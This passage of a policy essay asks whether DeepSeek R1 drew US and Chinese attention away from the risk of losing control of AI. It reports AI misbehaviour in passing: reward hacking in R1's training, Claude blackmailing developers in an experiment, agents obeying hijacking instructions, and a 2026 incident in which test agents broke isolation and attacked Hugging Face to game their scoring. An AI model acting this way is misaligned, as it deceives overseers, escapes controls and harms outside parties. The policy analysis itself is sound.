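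The original model also allows only one decision, made at the start. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two actors who learn over time, and the one behind may catch up or overtake the other. In each period, they can wait until they understand the technology better, build the most capable version, or build a weaker and safer one. This is closer to the position of governments after R1, when they still had time to respond before anyone built a superintelligence.

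### Bengio's warning and the case for a truce

When Yoshua Bengio presented his safety report in Paris in early February 2025, he drew a conclusion much like the race model's. He said DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety" (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025). He also complained that "the effort is going into who's going to win the race" instead of into avoiding something that "blows up in our face" (Clarke, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, 2025).

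Bengio worried that future systems, rather than R1, might escape control. In VinFuture's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he said that current systems posed little such danger because they were not smart enough and engineers could manage the risks, but he expected this might change within a few years.

Amodei shared the worry but favored a different policy. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology unless there was very strong evidence of danger. On this view, export controls can help safety by preserving a lead. He did not make this argument in his essay on DeepSeek.

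A politician can cite a close race as a reason to reject caution altogether. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, that second remark implies an enmity of at least 1, meaning that a Chinese win would be at least as bad as an AI disaster.

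The main counterargument is that a close race makes a truce more attractive. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at mile zero may as well run. If both start at mile zero and can agree to cancel the race, they should. A country that wants to avoid risking permanent defeat should therefore want to race less as its rival gets closer.

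The race model partly supports Goldstein and Salib. If the two teams could agree to take full precautions and give each an even chance of being first, the agreement would be worth 0.5 to each at enmity 1. A leader who is ahead by 0.6 has an expected value of 0.6 without the agreement and should refuse it, but a leader who is ahead by only 0.2 should accept. The smaller lead also brings an 80 percent risk of disaster if there is no agreement, so the leader has more to gain from one when the race is more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib's case for an agreement is therefore compatible with Bengio's warning about what happens without one.

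But the footrace leaves out how anyone would enforce the agreement. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two countries would share control and tax revenue equally. Each side would fear that the other was racing in secret, so the laboratory would have to stay at the frontier, and the two governments would need to check only the best models. They cite New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, as a precedent for verification, but acknowledge that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. They also expect the largest AI projects to need industrial facilities too conspicuous to hide.

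People also disagree about how much a small lead matters. Goldstein and Salib accept that each further step ahead in AI may benefit a country more than the last, but they argue that two countries near a tie gain least from the first steps. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think that once AI can do most AI research, even a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. If they are right, racing is most worthwhile when the countries are nearly tied, and that is also when secretly violating the truce would be most tempting. R1 could not settle this dispute because neither country's AI was yet doing most of the research.

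Singer and Sheehan, quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*, took a position between racing and a truce. They wrote that the United States should do everything it could to stay ahead, but also prepare for a world in which both countries had dangerously powerful systems. They suggested preparing through limited talks with China on how people can keep control of advanced AI. If a visible Chinese success makes negotiation more worthwhile, we should see officials start asking for such talks and citing the narrower gap as a reason.

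### How a foreign threat can displace other risks

A rival's success makes some AI risks easier to picture than others. Rendall and colleagues list three risks of an AI race: a country may be overtaken, the race may lead to war, or people may lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, and officials have departments, budgets and experience to deal with them. Loss of control is unfamiliar and involves no foreign opponent. After R1, a legislator with limited time for AI could easily have spent all of it on China.

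Abiri describes a stronger form of displacement, the "Regulation Sacrifice", which is the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Someone can hold this belief and still accept that AI could escape control, because they fear China more. Abiri objects that the leads gained this way are too short to justify the policy. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Test scores are a poor measure of the American lead, but his point holds if that lead is only a few months.

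Leaders can worry more about China without worrying less about losing control of AI. Fist, for example, used the contest with China to argue for research on understanding and controlling AI models. So more talk about China is evidence that one fear displaced the other only if the same people also talk less about loss of control. Their earlier beliefs matter too, because a supporter of the dominance doctrine who became more afraid of China in January 2025 had no fear of losing control to displace.

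### Confidence and a home industry

New confidence could lead Chinese officials to regulate AI more, as the Carnegie Endowment's theory of Chinese policy predicts. It could also convince them that light rules produced DeepSeek and that China could overtake the United States by moving a little faster. No evidence could disprove an explanation that allows both outcomes, so each needs its own test. The content of any new rules also matters. A requirement to label AI-generated text, for example, would be evidence of tighter control over information, but not necessarily of a fear of losing control of AI systems.

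A growing domestic AI industry could affect concern more directly. While the strongest models were all American, a Chinese official could reasonably treat loss of control as an American problem. R1 made that position harder to hold, and DeepSeek had already encountered reward hacking in its own training. This is also the only way a smaller capability gap would tend to narrow the gap in concern, since Chinese concern would grow as Chinese models improved.

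It would probably work slowly, though. Bengio fears systems that act on their own over long periods, and R1 could not even use a search engine. The month before R1 came out, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to Transformer. This is some sign of domestic attention, but R1 cannot have caused it, and signing requires little of a company. Tests that delayed a Chinese model or changed its design would be much better evidence.

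### Open weights and the cautious leader

One way to make advanced AI safer is for a careful developer to stay ahead and use its lead to find and fix problems before anyone else has an equally powerful system. Openly released weights weaken any such plan by raising every follower's capability at once, because a team can start from the downloaded model instead of its own earlier work.

Rivals' breakthroughs also bring more teams into the race. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a 67 percent risk of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five, assuming that capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and information is public. The University of Chicago's Harris policy school describes a newer model of companies racing to AGI, with a similar result. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed.

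People who download a model don't have to keep the original developer's precautions. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that further training of a public model could compromise its built-in protections. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and much better with a separate "risk control system" added. People who run their own copies can leave that system out. The least careful user's precautions then matter more than the careful developer's. If ten groups ran copies of a dangerous future model, and each independently had a 2 percent chance of losing control of it, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 18 percent.

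Most of the evidence so far is about misuse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 47* notes that Google closed accounts that misused its Gemini model, but nobody can track or stop the misuse of DeepSeek's open models. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* likewise warns that the models could be exploited because users can change their safety mechanisms. Open release also matters for loss of control, because no company or government could correct or switch off every copy of a model that began to act dangerously on its own.

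Open weights also have safety advantages. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says they speed up safety research, including his own group's, and help share power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. When a plan relies on one leader being cautious, outsiders who can examine that leader's models are also better placed to notice if the leader is not cautious.

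The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes a compromise in which developers release weights in tiers, based on how safe they have shown a model to be and what it could do in a given setting. Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open models, would have to agree. If they don't, a cautious American leader has only until those models catch up, which has mostly taken four to nine months since R1.

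## Did Washington pay less attention to loss of control?

The White House paid less attention to loss of control in 2025 than it had under Biden, but most of that change was under way or planned before Americans noticed R1. Attention in Congress did not clearly decline, and some members discussed loss of control at length five months after R1. By September 2026 the subject had returned to the centre of American debate, mainly because of what American AI systems had done.

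### What members of Congress said

The best test would be to compare how often members of Congress used terms such as "loss of control" and "superintelligence" before and after January 2025, but nobody seems to have published such a count. The closest substitute is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used one language model to look up every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. It found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously, about 4 percent of Congress. Some of these, including Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal, also worried about its dangers. Two Republican representatives, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were concerned only about losing an AI race to China.

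The writer calls the scoring subjective and noisy, and made the count well after R1, so the count can't show whether concern rose or fell. The number might be low because concern fell, or because few members had ever thought much about AGI, in which case R1 had little concern to displace.

Hearings better show what members were willing to say. At the Senate hearing of May 2025, Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, which fits the idea that the race had displaced concern about loss of control. A House hearing the next month, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", is evidence against it. The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing, two months after accusing DeepSeek of spying, censorship, theft and reliance on restricted chips. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from the film *The Matrix* and warned of a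 "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thought Congress had never discussed AGI so seriously.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports what several members said:

- Krishnamoorthi wanted nobody to release an AI system, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe". He was drafting an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.
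- Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. She also asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contain.
- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed its developers.
- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the risks of AI that automates AI research.
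- Seth Moulton, a Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.
- Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

Krishnamoorthi's record is the most useful of these because it lets us compare the two concerns in one person. He had helped lead the committee's investigation of DeepSeek, and in the week of the hearing he and the committee's Republican chairman also introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government. If fear of China had displaced fear of losing control, it should have done so in a politician like him, but he was acting on both. Tokuda connected the two more closely by treating a Chinese loss of control as an American problem. The main counterexample is Schumer, who had raised "doomsday scenarios" in 2023 but left them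 out of two short speeches about DeepSeek.

Politicians risk little by asking questions at a hearing, though. Transformer admits that its optimism might be "wishful thinking", and notes that most of the hearing was still about beating China. That summer Congress also came close to imposing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House passed the ban on 22 May 2025, and its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The ban never became law. Josh Hawley, whose January bill would have cut off nearly all exchange with Chinese AI, was reportedly one of the Republicans who asked the Senate leadership to drop it. Even those most alarmed about China did not always support deregulation.

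### A new name for the safety institute

The change is easier to see in the executive branch. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In the passages Abiri quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the dangers Vance described came from regulators and from authoritarian governments that steal AI or use it for surveillance and propaganda.

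In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the center as the industry's main government contact for testing, research and best practice, and as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

Dropping "safety" from the institute's name clearly showed different priorities, but a name is weak evidence of what the staff do. Like its predecessor, CAISI relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and tested their models. It became clearer in July what CAISI was supposed to look for.

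### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by stating that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its introduction adds that the country and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race." The three officials who signed it, among them David Sacks, praised Trump for rescinding Biden's "dangerous actions" on day one, referring to the policy that had required developers to report safety tests.

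The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* addresses the risks of AI in its last principle, which is that the government must prevent misuse and theft of the technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". The website version has a shorter introduction that mentions the AI race but not the risks.

The plan's detailed recommendations come closer to the problem of control than its opening would suggest. Four of its thirty headings are particularly relevant.

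| Subject | What the White House proposed | Reason it gave | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | A research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a contest for academics to test AI systems | Unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake | Direct |
| Evaluations | Guidelines for agencies, test sites, and meetings at least twice a year | Regulators and industry need to measure reliability | Indirect |
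| National security risks of frontier models | Tests by CAISI together with developers | Models may help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Mostly misuse |
| Incident response | AI added to the government's plans for cyber incidents | AI systems may fail and disrupt critical services | Useful after a failure of any kind |

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan's passage on interpretability. In it the White House concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output. People who fear loss of control start from the same premise, but argue that nobody should build much more powerful systems before understanding the present ones. The White House concluded instead that better understanding would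 let the armed forces use AI systems "to their fullest potential".

*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the American advocacy group ARI, puts the call for this research "at the heart" of the plan. That overstates its prominence, since it is tenth of the fifteen headings in the plan's first part, after free speech, manufacturing and scientific data. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes the provision more narrowly, as a response to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in national security.

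The motive may not matter much if the research is good. Tim Fist had asked Congress for a large interpretability programme in April partly for military reasons, but a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its operators would be just as useful to someone worried about extinction. However, the programme could also make the armed forces trust AI systems more and let them make decisions that people now make. This might make active loss of control less likely but passive loss of control more likely.

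None of the four provisions requires companies to do anything before releasing a model, whereas Biden's order had required them to report their tests. The plan demanded clearly less of developers than the order had, but it supported research on control more than one would have expected from the administration's speeches.

According to Transformer, the China specialist Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

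### How Chinese models became the risk

In 2023 the American government was mainly concerned with what a powerful model might do, regardless of who built it. After R1, officials increasingly also considered where a model came from. Fist told the House in April 2025 that cheap and capable Chinese models were a security concern in themselves. He said someone could build in backdoors that "we have no good way of detecting", or adjust a model to spread an ideology. He added that the risks were probably not acute as long as people used the models only as chatbots.

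The White House's Action Plan told CAISI to look for Communist Party talking points and censorship in Chinese models, and to assess the danger of backdoors and "other malicious behavior" when American companies use foreign systems. It also asked the intelligence agencies to gather information on foreign frontier AI projects. The plan treats the risks of American models partly as a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

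That reasoning makes sense for cyberattacks, because a capability that is safe with one user may be dangerous with another. It works less well for loss of control, because a system that escapes its developer is dangerous whatever the developer's nationality. The companies with the most capable models were American, so they would presumably face the problem first.

The word "safety" could change meaning in the same way. In 2026 Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded, in a post that Transformer quotes, that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. By that definition, a more dangerous American model could count as improving safety if it kept the United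 States ahead.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of these were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other federal agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls the evaluation the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

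In a hijacking test, evaluators give an AI agent a task and plant hostile instructions in the material it works with, to see whether it abandons the task to follow them. In a jailbreaking test, they present a harmful request in a form designed to get past the model's safeguards.

| Subject | CAISI's main finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test. It solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks |
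| Cost | One American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35 percent less than the best DeepSeek model at similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the hostile instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives |
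| Use | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, so the security results show DeepSeek's best performance. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords. The twelvefold figure is only a ratio, so judging whether to trust an agent with a password also requires the underlying rates.

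The findings that NIST announced covered ability, cost, security, censorship and popularity. None was about loss of control, which a test would look for in a model that pursues something nobody asked for or resists correction. The hijacking result is the closest, since the agent stops serving its user, but it starts serving an attacker, so a person is still directing it.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign systems "dangerous and shortsighted". A consultant quoted by Axios compared the models to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, "on steroids". In Congress, Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win votes for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. It supported the bill only indirectly, because the bill was about data security and CAISI had tested downloaded copies rather than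 DeepSeek's own service, as Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, made the angriest case against the evaluation, calling it "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford builds models without the usual safeguards and so has a stake in the matter, but some of the objections are sound:

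- CAISI's private tests can't be repeated by outsiders. This is true, though private questions are also harder for a developer to train on.
- CAISI should have included other open models, such as Meta's Llama, because open models generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones. Hartford doesn't mention that CAISI did test one open-weight American model, gpt-oss. But the other three American models were closed, so the comparison probably does mix up nationality with openness.
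- CAISI tested for Chinese bias and not for American bias. On the announced findings this seems right.
- CAISI counted downloads as part of a national security problem, although a copy running on someone's own computer sends nothing to China. This matters for spying but does not affect the hijacking and jailbreaking results, which apply to downloaded copies too.
- The evaluation gives no evidence of a backdoor. NIST's announcement does not claim any.

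Lutnick's statement gives some support to the charge that the evaluation was political, but CAISI's later work makes it harder to believe that the figures themselves were slanted. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, which reversed the earlier finding on cost and did not help promote American models.

CAISI's evaluations continued to cover much the same subjects, though, namely propaganda and misuse. In November 2025, it gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score." When it tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, it found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

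### Would this have happened without R1?

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, so any comparison of American policy before and after that date includes the effects of both events. The simplest alternative explanation is that a new administration with close ties to the technology industry would have cared less about loss of control whatever DeepSeek had done.

A good deal of evidence supports this. Among the officials in charge of AI policy, Sacks had invested in several AI companies, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm. Vance had worked for a fund run by the investor Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to back his 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Sam Altman personally. Transformer, which reported all of this,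 also quotes Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Krishnan's opinion may explain more than the money does. Somebody who thinks AGI is far off has little reason to fear losing control of it, and doesn't need a Chinese release to favour lighter rules.

| Change | Why it would probably have happened anyway | What R1 may have added |
|---|---|---|
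| Trump revokes Biden's order, January 2025 | The Republican platform had promised it in 2024 | An argument for the decision after the fact |
| Vance attacks "excessive regulation" in Paris, February | An order of 23 January had already made AI dominance national policy | A fresh example of a close competitor |
| The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June | The administration was dismantling Biden's AI policy | Nothing that anyone has identified |
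| The AI Action Plan, July | Trump had ordered it in January, before the market fell | More support for American open models and for testing Chinese ones |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, September | Officials had worried about Chinese technology for years | The choice of company, and most of the urgency |

Comparing Congress with the White House gives a rough test of whether R1 reduced concern about loss of control. Members of Congress heard about R1 just as the White House did, and many repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment". If R1 had been the main cause, concern should have fallen in both places, but the only clear decline was in the executive branch, where the people in charge had changed. The comparison is imperfect because the Senate had also changed hands that January and few members of Congress had been concerned to begin with.

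The effects of lobbying and R1 are hard to separate completely. Companies had used China as an argument against regulation since 2018, and R1 made the argument more convincing. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its founders would very likely have wanted such a fund without DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether donors would have given as much or voters listened as readily. According to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race dates from 2022, which would mean R1 at most helped it spread faster.

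### The return of concern in 2026

Members of Congress were thinking about many AI problems by 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a House session where members' worries included chatbots handling sensitive government data, fake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, raised an unusual version of the fear of losing control. He worried that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had reached a "moral" conclusion of its own.

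A much more alarming case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. This resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek had described in R1's training, but this time the agents attacked an outside company.

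OpenAI realised about a week after the attack that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. The incident arguably meets the European Union's definition of loss of control, which includes temporary loss, but not the stricter definition that Bengio's experts used.

Several people and companies that had stressed the race with China in early 2025 changed their emphasis in the weeks that followed:

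- OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for voluntary cooperation and relief from state rules. In September 2026 it lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that it also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".
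- Amodei's essay on DeepSeek had left out loss of control. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman said he agreed.
- Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.

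OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons for some of this. A company whose AI agents have just attacked another firm benefits from looking responsible, and national rules might bind its competitors or replace stricter state laws. But both companies also had such interests in 2025, when they argued differently.

Sanders went furthest. On 3 September he announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and repeated his call for a pause on advanced AI development, citing company leaders who acknowledge "that they are losing control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

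Some warnings came from inside the companies. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said they carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing "other, less responsible AI developers". This closely resembles the situation that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, in which a competitor makes people less careful without making them less afraid. Marks did not say the other developers were Chinese, and as an Anthropic employee he could easily have meant American ones.

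The president did not share the new mood. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and create a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that he refused to slow development. Earlier in September, Bessent had said that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

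These events suggest that any effect of R1 on attention was fairly short. Concern about loss of control returned even though Chinese competition had not eased. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. If Chinese breakthroughs reliably drew attention away from loss of control, Kimi K3 should have done so too. But this is only one case, and an attack by hundreds of AI agents would probably have held attention despite almost any other news.

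DeepSeek's releases could affect policy for longer than they held Washington's attention. CAISI still had instructions to examine Chinese models for propaganda and backdoors, and officials who opposed a pause could point to Chinese models that were only months behind. In September 2026 the developers themselves were asking for binding federal rules that Congress had not passed. The race with China may explain part of that delay, but R1 probably contributed little, since the administration had rejected such rules before DeepSeek's app reached the top of the charts.

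## Did Beijing pay less attention to loss of control?

There is little sign that Beijing paid less attention to loss of control after R1. Chinese officials and their advisers wrote about it in more detail in 2025 than in 2024, and in still more detail in 2026. But much of this work had begun before R1, and almost none of it required developers to do anything. Meanwhile, the government put far more effort into getting people to use AI.

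### What was under way before R1

In a set of ethical norms issued in 2021, China's science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control". A more explicit warning followed in September 2024, when TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the internet regulator. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. In January 2025 the committee issued a draft plan for 24 current and future standards to put the framework into practice. Its proposals included a guide to safety guardrails against loss of control. The committee must have prepared most of the plan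 before R1 came out.

The companies' promises also came before R1. On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. DeepSeek was one of them, and the figure of sixteen that sometimes appears counts only the others. The organiser was an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, lists what the companies promised:

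- staff dedicated to safety
- tests in which people try to make a model misbehave
- stronger data security
- more secure software and hardware
- more openness and outside oversight
- research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots

The last promise comes closest to loss of control, but none of the six is specifically about it. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the list with the commitments that mostly Western developers had made in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories were supposed to define "red lines", meaning capabilities too dangerous to accept, and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese list has much less on this and more on data, infrastructure and open-source software. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that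 it welcomed AI.

Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises, but the promises may matter more than they would in the United States. The same alliance drew up voluntary pledges in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT also asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how their safety teams and tests worked.

The results were thin. In July 2025 CAICT published 43 common practices, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference calls relatively generic. Five more companies had signed by then. A revised text asked signatories to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess misuse in high-risk settings, but it no longer mentioned agents or robots, which made it vaguer on the subject nearest to loss of control. That November the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit,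 published a table that lists a safety framework for each of the five American developers it covers but none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives another reason not to read too much into the similarity with Seoul. It argues that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A company that promises safety tests in China may mainly mean tests for answers the Party dislikes.

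On 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier and one of its seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect. He said China "will not engage in reckless international competition". R1 had been released only the day before, so it is unlikely to have influenced the speech.

### A safety institute that faces abroad

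In February 2025, at the Paris summit where Vance criticised regulation, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

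CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations. Its founding members were:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- three state-backed laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks close to the government, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

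Unlike the others, CCID has little connection with AI and mostly supports industry bodies such as the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may do the same for CnAISDA, or may be there to argue for development among so many people concerned with safety.

Several of the people involved had warned about catastrophe for years. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote a *Science* article warning of "an irreversible loss of human control". Fu Ying,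 a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association abroad.

The British and American institutes test companies' models. CnAISDA apparently doesn't, and Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget. The British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one.

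Some members do test models themselves. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI, and a companion report examined 18 leading models for warning signs such as deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. The report's tests are much closer to a test for loss of control than anything in CAISI's announced findings on DeepSeek. But the report is the laboratory's own research, and a developer can ignore it.

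CnAISDA's launch document also addresses loss of control directly, calling for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their own institutes a month earlier.

Singer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the state supported CnAISDA. The first, which they think is more likely to be the main one, is that Beijing wanted a seat in international discussions of frontier AI. CnAISDA provided one without imposing requirements on Chinese developers or making the government choose one institution over its rivals. The second is that leaders had begun to share the experts' worries. R1 might have contributed to this, because Chinese leaders would find a danger from a Chinese laboratory harder to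 ignore than one from a foreign product most of their citizens can't use.

CnAISDA's design fits the first explanation better, because an organisation meant only for talking to foreigners would look much like it. But both explanations could be true, since officials may have wanted the seat while the scientists who filled it wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

R1's release does not explain the idea or the plan for CnAISDA. Zeng had already shown a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", nearly a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name.

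Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. CnAISDA did fairly well. It organised the first of the conference's main sessions devoted to safety, and an official from the state planning commission publicly confirmed that the government supported the association. But the session's most specific result was the revised set of voluntary commitments, so it gave CnAISDA no power over developers.

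### What official documents said in 2025

Three other official texts of 2025 mattered more than the rest. They differ a good deal in how directly they address loss of control.

| Text | What it contains on control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of the Politburo's study session, April | A warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and a call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | Guides officials but puts no specific duty on developers |
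| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July | Shared safety testing, emergency response and research on interpretability | None, and no body responsible for carrying it out |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September | An explicit scenario of AI escaping control, and ways to interrupt it | Voluntary, but a basis for later standards |

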